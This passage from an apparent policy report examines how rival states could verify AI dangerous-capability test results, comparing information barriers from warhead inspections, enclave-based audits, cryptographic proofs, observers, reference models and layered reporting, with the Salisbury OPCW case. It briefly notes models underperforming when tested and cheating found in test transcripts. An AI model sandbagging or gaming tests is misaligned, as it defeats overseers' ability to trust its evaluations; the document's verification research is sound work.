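The restriction makes the analysis less informative, and the OPCW laboratory says it may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. The treaty library held more than 5,000 chemicals in 2014, while the world's main register of substances listed over 110 million. A clean result means only that the software found no match in the library, and the laboratory warns that the library may lack the chemical a plant is making.

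False alarms are also harder to investigate without the other libraries, since some harmless substances have fingerprints similar to those of nerve agents. Mallard (2008), in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, found that checking how long a substance takes to pass through the machine ruled out all the false matches he had identified for one important family of agents. For another family, there was too little timing data to guarantee this.

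The OPCW accepts these limits mainly where the question is narrow. At a factory, inspectors check for undeclared chemicals from the treaty's lists. If a state alleges chemical weapons use, the analysis extends to any relevant chemical, listed or not. An AI testing body could likewise restrict output for routine tests and look more widely after a specific allegation. The tested state would also have to use its right to secrecy sparingly. The UK government warns companies that routinely limiting inspectors' access will cause suspicion and lead to more questions.

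AI tests have no equivalent of the chemical library, because nobody can list in advance every form that a dangerous ability might take. If software showed the testers only the number of successes, they could also miss cheating of the kind METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers therefore need to see the transcripts, and the restriction should apply to what they pass on. This still exposes the tested state's information to the testers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

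### What each form gives away

The table assumes a single report on one model, with selected transcripts in the technical report. Repeated reports reveal more in every column.

| Secret | Threshold verdict | Graded level | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Clues from running costs, settings and the way the model works through a task |
| Ability profile | Which side of one line the model is on, or that it is close to it | A rough position, often for each field | Strengths and weaknesses task by task |
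| Test content | Very little, though repeated attempts add up | Slightly more, especially with separate levels for each field | Task formats, examples and scores that a developer can train against |
| Hazardous method | At most, that a dangerous method exists | The field and rough severity of the danger | Possibly a working method, unless the testing body removes it |

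## How far a recipient state can check each kind of report

A short report protects secrets by omitting information, which also gives a recipient state less to check. The recipient may distrust the tested state, the testing body or both, and its options depend on which part of the result it doubts.

### Five questions

Doubts about a test result come down to five questions:

- *Identity*: did the testers have the right model, or did the developer hand over a weaker version?
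- *Procedure*: did they run the agreed test, with the agreed tools and budget?
- *Output*: does the report give the result that the test produced?
- *Validity*: does the test measure the ability that states care about?
- *Elicitation*: did the testers bring out the model's full ability?

A model's identity is hard to confirm because its answers don't reveal which weights produced them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on checking proprietary AI services, notes that attacking a model can expose known problems but cannot confirm that a company is serving the expected version. A test may also not be valid evidence for the claim based on it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, finds that companies often test narrow tasks and then claim general abilities such as "reasoning". Elicitation is difficult because a model may perform below its ability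 when someone tests it.

From the report alone, a recipient state can answer these questions only to a limited extent:

| Question | Threshold verdict | Graded level | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No | No | Partly, from the stated version and settings |
| Procedure | No | No | Partly, from the method and sample transcripts |
| Output | No | No | Partly, by looking for inconsistencies |
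| Validity | Only if the threshold and a description of the test are public | Only if the criteria and a description of the tests are public | Largely, except for secret tasks |
| Elicitation | No | No | Can reveal too little effort, but cannot show that the effort was enough |

A state can find honest mistakes in a technical report more easily than fraud, because a careful forger would make the intervals and transcripts look right. After a model's release, a state can also buy access and repeat some of the tasks, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. This works badly if the public version refuses dangerous requests, and it is impossible if the developer does not release the model.

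The reports that companies publish today allow even less checking than the table suggests. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% using the information released with them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers underestimate their models' capabilities through weak elicitation and share too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

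### Proving that a model can, and that it cannot

One witnessed success can prove that a model has an ability. If a recipient state writes a new program with a hidden flaw, brings it to the test and watches the model find the flaw, the answer cannot have been in the training data. The witnesses only have to make sure that no human expert is helping the model.

A recipient state can check some mathematical results without being present at the test. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* describes ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model solved. The solutions included proofs that anyone can download and check by machine within minutes. Such a proof is good evidence that the problem is solved, even for a state that distrusts OpenAI, but it doesn't show which model wrote it or how many attempts failed.

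No exhibit can prove that a model lacks an ability. The reason is not mainly statistical. Suppose a recipient state draws five networks at random from the testing body's collection, and the model takes over all five. A model with a true success rate of 50% would do this with probability

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

so even this small demonstration is good evidence that the model is above a 50% threshold. If it fails on all five, the arithmetic is identical, but the failures count only against the model as the testers ran it. More working time or a better tool might have turned them into successes. Testing more tasks doesn't solve this. After 100 failures in 100 independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, still only for the same tools, time and instructions.

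Better elicitation can therefore overturn a verdict of "below" but not a sound verdict of "above". For dangerous abilities, recipient states need to rely on the verdict of "below", which nobody can demonstrate. Scher and Thiergart list "proof of sufficient capability elicitation" among the requirements for verification, and warn that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

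A testing body could make the limits of a "below" verdict clear by stating how much work testers put into eliciting the model's capabilities and when the verdict expires. A state can assess a claim such as "below, after 2,000 hours of work by testers, valid for six months". Rivals would learn a little more from this than from "below" alone, but nothing about how the model works.

### Warhead inspections behind an information barrier

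Nuclear arms control has had a similar problem for decades. If a treaty limits warheads, inspectors need to know that an object in a container is a real warhead and not a decoy. Its radiation would help to show this but would also reveal secrets of its design, so the host state cannot let inspectors see the measurements.

The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret and releases only an agreed, non-secret result. A detector and a computer sit inside a closed system, and the inspectors see a display that shows "pass" or "fail".

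The host has to be sure that this system doesn't leak information, while the inspectors need *authentication*, meaning assurance that the displayed answer reflects the measurement. The host will worry about a hidden memory or transmitter if the inspectors bring the equipment, and the inspectors will worry about a hidden switch that turns every result into a pass if the host supplies it.

One partial remedy is to build ten identical systems and let the inspectors choose one at random to use and take apart the other nine. If a host has tampered with one system, there is only a one in ten chance that the inspectors will use it, and a host who has tampered with more will be caught. This works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering.

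An American system called TRIS identifies an object by comparing its gamma radiation with a stored *template*, the pattern of a known object of the same type (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2020). It needs only 16 numbers and is based on an earlier system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas had used since 1994 to identify containers of plutonium warhead cores. The measurement therefore works well, but Glaser and colleagues state that no information barrier had by then been successfully authenticated, mostly because inspectors could not establish trust in the hardware, software and template.

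That statement describes the position in 2020. A demonstration of new equipment would not be enough to overturn it, as the closest precedent shows. The United States once certified an information barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present. The visitors could not authenticate the barrier, so they could only accept or reject the answer the American machine displayed.

Glaser and colleagues propose to make the equipment simple enough to inspect. The host measures one of its own warheads in private, reduces the radiation to 12 numbers and punches them into a card. At the first inspection, the system reads the card and displays its *hash*, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. The inspectors then choose a reference warhead, perhaps straight from the front of a missile, and the system compares it with the card. It calculates

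χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ are the 12 numbers on the card and Nᵢ are the new measurements. A value below 30 is a pass, and measurement noise would make a genuine item fail about once in 1,000 tests. When Glaser and colleagues measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, it passed every time.

At later inspections, the inspectors check that the card has the same hash and then see a pass or a fail for each object. If the host agrees, it can reveal selected numbers through a few holes in a mask that hides the rest of the card.

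The computer uses the 6502, a processor design from the 1970s with a few thousand transistors. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has about 80 billion. Inspectors might hope to examine a 6502 completely, but they could not completely examine the hardware that a frontier model needs.

### A measurement with nothing to hide

Glaser and Barak had earlier worked with the physicist Robert Goldston on a more radical idea, which they published in *Nature* in 2014. In their *zero-knowledge protocol*, the inspectors see every reading and still learn nothing about the design. It works like this:

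1. The two sides agree on a total, say 1,000 counts, that every detector should show at the end.
2. The host knows how many neutrons pass through a genuine warhead to each detector. If one detector would count 300, the host secretly preloads it with 700, and does the same for all the others. It prepares at least two identical sets.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind a trusted reference warhead and which goes behind the object under inspection.
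4. A neutron source fires through both objects, and the detectors add the new counts to the preloaded ones.
5. The inspectors read all the detectors. Behind a genuine warhead, each shows about 1,000.

A detector preloaded with 700 counts would reach 1,000 behind a warhead that lets through 300 neutrons, but 1,100 behind a decoy that lets through 400. The random noise on 1,000 counts is about √1,000 ≈ 32, so the decoy would stand out. The host could hide the difference by preloading one set of detectors with 600 instead of 700, but only if that set ended up behind the decoy. The host has a one in two chance of guessing which set will go there, and about a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly in all of ten rounds.

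The inspectors learn nothing from an honest test because they could have predicted the result. The noise also reveals nothing if the host gives the preloaded counts the right random variation, because the noise in the sum then depends only on the agreed total. Physicists at Princeton later demonstrated the idea on blocks of steel and aluminium.

Both designs check whether one object matches another. This is easy for AI models, because copies of a model's weights are identical to the last bit and their hashes match, whereas two warheads of the same type differ slightly. But a testing body wants to know what a model can do, and there is no template for ability. The most dangerous model may be one that resembles no earlier model.

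Inspectors choose the reference warhead from a missile because the host is unlikely to keep decoys on its deployed weapons. A testing body could take a similar precaution by collecting the model from a data centre that is serving customers, at a time the body chooses, instead of relying on a copy the developer has prepared for the test.

### Attestable Audits

The closest AI counterpart to an information barrier is a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The hardware can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program ran on which data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when its developer and the auditor do not trust each other. Their method has three steps:

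1. *Preparation.* If the model is too large for the enclave, the enclave compresses it and signs a statement that links the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
2. *Audit.* The auditor and the developer each check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted test and the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, together with a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the tasks. Both go into a public log.
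3. *Use.* When customers later use the model in an enclave, the enclave checks that its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a statement that it came from the audited model.

If the hardware is sound, a recipient state can use the log to check identity, procedure and output without seeing the weights or the tasks. It doesn't have to trust the auditor's computers or staff, a point *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes in proposing the same idea for funding decisions. Even a pass/fail verdict could come with this kind of evidence.

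An attestation can prove that an enclave ran a test exactly as agreed, but not that the test was valid or the elicitation adequate. Using an enclave also makes good elicitation harder, because testers normally read transcripts, change their tools and try again, while the enclave runs a fixed program and releases one number. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could support more flexible tests, but the two sides would have to specify in detail which code may run and what the testers may see.

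Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. The enclave had no access to graphics processors, the chips that normally run such models:

| Measure | Enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

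The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave. If each of the 400 runs in the invented cyber test needed a million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), even this small model would take nearly seven years on one enclave, against about 23 days on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics processors to cut the extra cost to as little as five times.

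The enclave had to run a compressed model with a shorter context, which scored 7.5 points lower. In a test of dangerous abilities, a drop that large could change a model's result from "above" to "inconclusive". The attestation from the preparation step proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable.

Everything also depends on the hardware manufacturer, whose secret key signs the attestations. For the prototype this is Amazon, and the obvious hardware for larger models comes from Nvidia, so China would have to accept an American company's signature on the test of an American model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, which lets each party choose the attestation it trusts. But one broken system is enough to leak the model or the tasks. With three independent systems that each have a 10% chance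 of being broken, an attacker could forge all three attestations with a probability of only 0.1%, but could steal the secrets with a probability of

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Recipient states would gain most from the extra systems, while the tested state would bear most of the added risk.

Schnabl and colleagues count on an enclave's encrypted memory to stop an attacker with access to the machine, though they cite several published attacks on such systems. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, noting that Nvidia's enclaves were not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Their caution seems right for rival states. If the test runs in the developer's data centre, the tested state controls the building and has as much time as it likes to attack the hardware.

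### Cryptographic proofs

Mathematical proofs could replace trust in the developer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which the developer first publishes a commitment to its model, such as a hash of the weights. It then returns each result with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights.

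To make a whole evaluation verifiable, the developer proves that the model produced each of its answers to the test questions, then combines the proofs into one statement about the score. South and colleagues worked out this approach in 2024, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern running AI systems, calls their work foundational.

These proofs address the same three questions as an attestable audit, without requiring trust in a chip. However, the party that computes the proof normally needs both the weights and the test questions, so a developer that computes it would normally see the held-out tasks. An enclave can hide the tasks from the developer, which makes it better for secret tests than a proof the developer computes.

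A cyber test is harder to check because the model sends commands to a simulated network, and its next step depends on the network's reply. A proof about the model doesn't cover the network, so someone would also have to prove or attest that the network behaved as agreed.

For now, the main obstacle is cost. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that proofs for small models that work on tables of data take less than a second to produce and 135 to 327 milliseconds to check. For frontier models, *Beyond Training* puts the cost orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. It rates the technique "Requires R&D" and reports that none of the four vendors it examined had a product.

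*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the work by checking only a sample of a calculation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values, as if sealing each one in a numbered envelope. The checker then asks the developer to open a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds but makes the proofs somewhat larger.

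The price is certainty. In the simplest kind of sampling, if 10% of the values are false, 44 random checks will catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%.

If only one value in a million is false, the same checks will almost always miss it. Anchuri and colleagues use statistical properties of neural networks to detect cheating. Recipient states would want to know how well this works against a government that designs its changes to avoid detection. The tested state would also want to know what others could learn from the opened values.

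Their paper also covers the case where two competing servers claim different outputs for the same calculation. A referee can find the first step on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps it searches, and then check only that step. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The method finds the right answer if at least one server is honest. However, both servers need the model's weights, which a tested state will not readily give to a second party.

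With either a proof or an attestation, a matching hash shows that the testers ran the model the developer had committed to, but not that this is the developer's strongest model or the one its government uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the hash with that of the deployed model, or re-running part of the training to link the weights to a declared training run.

### Observers, joint tests and reference models

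Some checks need little or no cryptography, and states could begin using them much sooner. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors watch the tests alongside the developer's researchers. An observer can see which machine the model runs on, how long the testers work on elicitation and whether anyone discards a bad run.

Observers can also choose results to repeat. If a body has falsified 10 of 100 task results and an observer picks 20 tasks at random, there is about a 90% chance of picking at least one falsified result. A different answer on the second run doesn't prove fraud, because model outputs are usually partly random. To rule out chance, the testers would have to record the random settings and reproduce the original run exactly, which is difficult on large clusters of AI chips.

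The more an observer sees, the more information they can take back to their own country. For inspections of computer code, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their own country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes computing clusters the size of a small data centre, whose security both sides can confirm. Such a cluster would act as an information barrier, because large amounts of data can enter it but only a small answer, such as whether the model complies with a rule, can leave.

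Joint test design helps with validity, which neither enclaves nor proofs can address. A government that helped write a test can insist on a minimum elicitation effort, and would find it hard to dismiss the test later as foreign propaganda. The non-public tests in the DeepSeek case were open to that dismissal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers technical talks between the United States and China on testing for dangerous abilities "delicate but doable". They are delicate because designing such a test can come close to working out how to build the ability itself.

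Allies have already tested a model together: in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, and met weekly to coordinate. They aimed to learn how to work together, not to produce new results, and NIST acknowledges that two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models from one another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent for rivals, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

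A testing body could also prove its competence on *reference models*, which are models of known ability that someone adds to the tests without telling the testers which they are. Under the 100-task rule described earlier, a reference model with a true success rate of 30% should be rated "below" 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% should be rated "above" equally often. If six such models are each as likely to be strong as weak, a body that invents its verdicts has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. A reference model that succeeds only with a particular tool or many hours of work would also show whether the testers can elicit abilities that are hard to bring out.

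Testers may recognise the reference models, which would weaken the check. Models have distinctive writing styles, and a new frontier model will probably be more capable than any model whose ability states already know. Testers who guess which model is which could test the new model less carefully than the references.

Open-weight models are useful as references even if everyone recognises them, because every state can download one and measure it with its own tests. The testing body could test an open model and a closed one with the same tasks and settings, then publish a full technical report on the open model and only a verdict on the closed one. A recipient state could then judge the test by comparing the reported results for the open model with its own.

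The checks overlap, but they cover different questions:

| Check | Identity | Procedure | Output | Validity | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit, if the hardware is sound | Matches a hash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Matches a hash | For fixed calculations | Yes | No | No |
| Observers | Partly | Yes, for what they see | Partly | No | Show the effort made |
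| Joint test design | No | No | No | Partly | Sets a minimum effort |
| Reference models | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### What verification research says about testing

Baker and colleagues treat checking evaluation results as one part of a larger task. Their framework shows how a state could pass every test and still cheat, by declaring one model and having it properly tested while training another in secret. Verifying a test result is therefore useful only if someone also checks that the tested state has accounted for its large computing clusters. They warn that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will look for that part.

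Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on technology: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the human layers need relatively little preparation. In a capability test, an engineer could reveal that the company submitted a weakened model, which a hash cannot show. Whether anyone does so depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

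Their study assumes that a suitable test exists, and leaves open whether a model that scores below a given line is safe enough. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, but effective testing as a long-term scientific project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology. That finding does not automatically apply to limits on models' abilities, which are harder to measure than the number of chips in a building. The United Nations' scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that developers' reports on their own models cannot replace external verification.

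Political opinion is more divided. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected the comparison with Cold War arms control. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was talking about whether China would keep a promise to slow down, which is harder to check than a single test result. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* and looks to cryptographic proofs that would convince outsiders without revealing a model's weights. Sacks is right about the difficulty of verifying secret models and verdicts that a model lacks an ability. He is too pessimistic about verifying that a declared model produced a particular score, because the remaining problems there are mostly engineering.

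On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which examines how broad goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that another country can check. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. For capability tests, observers would fall under the first kind, cryptographic proofs under the second, and secure chips or data centres under the third. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust, and the history of information barriers supports starting with that step.

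## Giving different readers different versions

A testing body doesn't have to choose one kind of report for everybody. Under *layered reporting*, it issues several versions of the same result with different amounts of detail, and a rule or an official decides who reads which. For the invented cyber test, the layers could look like this:

| Reader | Version | Event that releases it |
|---|---|---|
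| The public | Threshold verdict, decision rule, model version and date | The end of the test |
| All recipient states | Graded level, score interval, main limits, names of the tests | The end of the test |
| Experts from several states, reading on the testing body's premises | Technical report without secret tasks or methods of attack | A verdict of "above" or "inconclusive", or a formal objection |
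| The developer | Dangerous failures it needs to repair | The final verdict, too late to help it tune another attempt |
| The public | Harmless tasks and transcripts | The body stops using the tasks |

What triggers the release of the technical report matters as much as who reads it. If every objection releases the report, a rival state will object every time, so the treaty would have to limit objections. If only "above" and "inconclusive" verdicts release it, nobody outside the body examines the "below" verdicts, which recipient states most need to trust. The body could also show the experts a random selection of the "below" reports, much as observers could pick task results to repeat.

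### Who decides, and on what ground

Two published texts address who gets to read the results, and neither gives a state a right to any particular version. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence (AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity) and create an agency to enforce the ban.

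Under *Article XIII*, the agency's officials test models at its own facilities or in monitored computing clusters. They may tell states which tests they ran, and the agency may provide a summary of the results. The Director-General may release details to states or the public if he or she thinks this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction".

All of these are permissions, so an agency that told states nothing would still comply. *Article IX* is stricter about checks on banned research, which must be reported to the agency's Executive Council. The difference is probably because the tests are meant to show the agency whether to tighten the limits on training. Extinction is also an odd ground for releasing results on ordinary threats, since a Director-General who took it literally would withhold results about a model that could shut down hospitals but not end humanity.

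The Canadian institute's guidance, published by ISED, presumes openness but lets whoever ran the test decide what to share. The public gets enough to understand the result. "Trusted actors", such as governments, networks of evaluators and oversight bodies, can get more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Before sharing a method of defeating safeguards, evaluators should work out what a reader could infer from it.

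| | Draft treaty | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency, and the Director-General for details | Each evaluator |
| Ground for giving more | Possible reduction in the risk of extinction | The reader's role and legitimate need |
| Ground for withholding | Security of sensitive information | Misuse, safety, contamination of the tests |
| Recourse for a refused state | A general dispute procedure | None |

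The Canadian grounds are better because they relate to what a reader would do with the information. But "trusted" is hard to apply between rivals. ISED cites members of the international network of testing institutes as an example of trustworthy recipients. China is not a member, so a Chinese official would have to persuade each evaluator separately.

The treaty's dispute procedure gives a state that has been refused a report a little more recourse. *Article XI* in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate version of the draft, lets a state raise any concern about how the treaty works. The state it complains about must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The five-day limit halves the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, according to the commentary *Article XI Dispute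 Resolution*. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can step in and provide "appropriate information". A state could complain about a withheld report this way, but the deadlines bind other states, not the Director-General.

The separate version also guarantees more information to powerful states. Its technical body must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while other states are not guaranteed even a summary. Those two countries initially make up the Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. China could therefore probably stop the Director-General from showing Brazil the details of a Chinese model. The website's version of *Article III* is less lopsided, because a conference of all the parties elects the council.

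The drafters realistically expect Washington and Beijing to insist on analysing the evidence themselves. But the fullest version would then go to the readers best able to copy a rival's model. A testing body that wanted both powers to join would have to keep design secrets out of its own files, since anything it recorded about one side's models would reach the other.

### The Salisbury reports

The OPCW, which runs the chemical weapons inspections, has also used layered reporting in a dispute between states. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Nicholas Bailey, a police officer, also went to hospital. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

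An OPCW team collected blood and environmental samples from 21 to 23 March. It also took portions of samples that British authorities had collected, so that its laboratories could check the British analysis. Two laboratories from the OPCW's approved network analysed the blood, and two others analysed the environmental samples.

The OPCW then had three versions of its findings. The public version was *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), a two-page note dated 12 April. In it, the OPCW confirmed Britain's findings about the identity of the chemical and described it as highly pure, but did not name it. A classified report for member states gave the name and structure. The laboratories' own reports stayed with the OPCW's staff.

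In *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (2018), Britain's representative, Peter Wilson, said that Britain had asked the OPCW to circulate the classified report to other governments without redaction, and that every delegation had the same text. By his account, the report described who had handled the samples at each stage and recorded that all four laboratories had detected the nerve agent. States could therefore check much more than the public could.

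On 14 April, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, made part of the deepest layer public. RFE/RL reported that he cited confidential information from a Swiss laboratory's report of 27 March and said it showed the presence of BZ, a drug that incapacitates people by disturbing their minds. Lavrov linked BZ to Western arsenals. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* quotes him as asking why the OPCW had left the finding out of its report.

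Lavrov had named the laboratory at Spiez in a speech. *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a post on the specialist blog The Trench, quotes the laboratory's spokesman as saying that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. The post adds that in the same speech Lavrov acknowledged the discovery of A-234, a Novichok nerve agent whose name the public summary had withheld.

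The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied four days later in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The OPCW's laboratory had put 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ, into a control sample, which has known contents and tests whether a laboratory detects them. Two laboratories reported it. According to Üzümcü, 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, and no laboratory had identified any other chemical in them.

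If this explanation is right, Lavrov may have had a line from a genuine report. A laboratory that did not know which sample was the control would list 3Q like any other finding, and only someone with the key to the samples could interpret it. The explanation is specific and fits the other evidence, including the fact that Lavrov acknowledged A-234. It is much more likely than an OPCW cover-up, which all four laboratories would have had to tolerate.

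Even with the layered versions, the two sides disagreed about what the report contained. Lavrov claimed that it did not mention BZ, whereas Üzümcü said it duly reflected the laboratories' findings on 3Q. Both could be correct if the report recorded the control results without using the name BZ. Only member states, not newspaper readers, could check whether it did.

The Russian ambassador, Shulgin (2018), asked in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* for the chemical and spectral data behind the conclusions and claimed that the OPCW had given them only to Britain. Üzümcü said that, to protect the laboratories' identities, the OPCW does not share their full reports with member states. Although every state received the same document, Britain had more evidence because it had run its own analysis and could compare its data with the report.

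The wording of the summary caused another quarrel. The OPCW confirmed "the findings of the United Kingdom" without naming the chemical, so readers had to get the name from Britain. Wilson treated this as confirmation of a Novichok. Shulgin objected that the word "Novichok" appeared nowhere in the report, and accused Britain of claiming that the OPCW had traced the chemical to Russia. Wilson told the same meeting that the OPCW had not identified the country of origin, and argued for Russian responsibility on other grounds. An AI testing body would invite the same confusion if it confirmed "the developer's finding" without stating what the finding was.

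Russia did not accept the explanation. In Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*, Russian official Viktor Kholstov asked why laboratories that already held OPCW certificates needed a control sample. He also said that the OPCW had confirmed BZ in the Skripals' samples, though Üzümcü's published statement mentions only its precursor, 3Q, and places it in the control sample. Kholstov raised further doubts by citing medical details from the classified report, but outsiders could not check those details against the original.

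The case is a poor model for AI because Britain controlled the release of a report that supported its position. A tested state would have strong reasons to withhold an embarrassing result. The kinds of facts made public also changed. After the same nerve agent poisoned two more people that summer, the public summary from the OPCW (2018) gave the purity of a sample as 97–98%, a figure absent from the Salisbury summary. A treaty should specify in advance which facts belong in each version.

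### Certificates for security products

Vendors of smart cards, firewalls and other security products have long used fixed layers of documentation. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating such products, the vendor writes a *security target*, a statement of what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this statement and writes a detailed evaluation technical report for a national certification body. That body reviews the work, then publishes a certificate and a shorter certification report.

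The laboratory's report stays restricted because it can contain the vendor's designs and details of possible attacks. The public normally gets the security target, sometimes with proprietary details removed. A buyer can see what the laboratory tested, in which version of the product, and how thoroughly, but not the working papers.

The certification body reads the laboratory's full report and writes the public one, much as the OPCW's staff did after Salisbury. Under the same scheme, a laboratory evaluating a smart card built on an already certified chip can receive a special version of the chip's technical report with the facts it needs. An AI testing body could prepare a similar version of its report for a government that wanted to use the model in a power grid.

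More than 30 countries recognise certificates issued under the scheme, generally only at the lower assurance levels, and their certification bodies review one another's work. China is not among them. The agreement therefore shows that states will accept a short public report backed by a restricted one when they trust each other's institutions, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals would do the same.

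A public certificate also cannot reveal flaws that the testing laboratory missed. In 2017, researchers discovered that software in certain Infineon security chips generated encryption keys that attackers could break. Products with these chips had Common Criteria certificates, and the flaw affected hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards. The researchers found it by studying keys the chips had produced, not by reading the certification reports. Recipient states could not study a closed AI model this way, so they depend more on someone competent reading the restricted version of the report.

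### Leaks, unequal readers and faulty summaries

Restricted reports become harder to protect as the number of readers grows. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, independently of the others. With ten readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 190 it is

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85%.

A body that sends a document to nearly every government should therefore write it assuming it will become public. The Salisbury leak may not have come from a reader. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* quotes Wilson as suggesting that Russia might have hacked the laboratories, so restricting the list of readers only partly protects against leaks.

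Partial leaks can be worse than complete ones. An AI testing body that checked its testers by mixing in reference models of known ability would run the same risk as the OPCW did with its control sample. A leaked table might show "model C" taking over 95% of the networks, and a rival could present that as the tested state's score when model C was a reference model. The body would need permission to publish the missing context within hours. It should also let its laboratories speak publicly once somebody has named them.

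Unequal access is easier to defend when it is based on what readers could do with the material, such as train a model on the harmless tasks. A rule based on alliances would give excluded states a reason to reject every unfavourable verdict. Reading rooms make access less unequal because experts from rival states can read the same pages without taking copies home, though they can still remember what they read.

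A summary can also diverge from the findings without dishonesty. The summary in the GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, omitted the word "precautionarily" from the biological rating. The simplest remedy is a form on which the body would copy the score, interval, verdict and main limits from fixed fields in the full report. A reader from outside the testing team would then certify that the two agree. States that cannot see the full report would have more reason to trust the certificate if that reader came from a rival state.

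### A fingerprint of the full report

Even an accurate summary leaves recipient states wondering whether the body will rewrite the full report once a dispute begins. On the day it issues the verdict, the body can rule this out by publishing a hash of the report, like the fingerprint of the warhead card:

c = H(r ‖ R),

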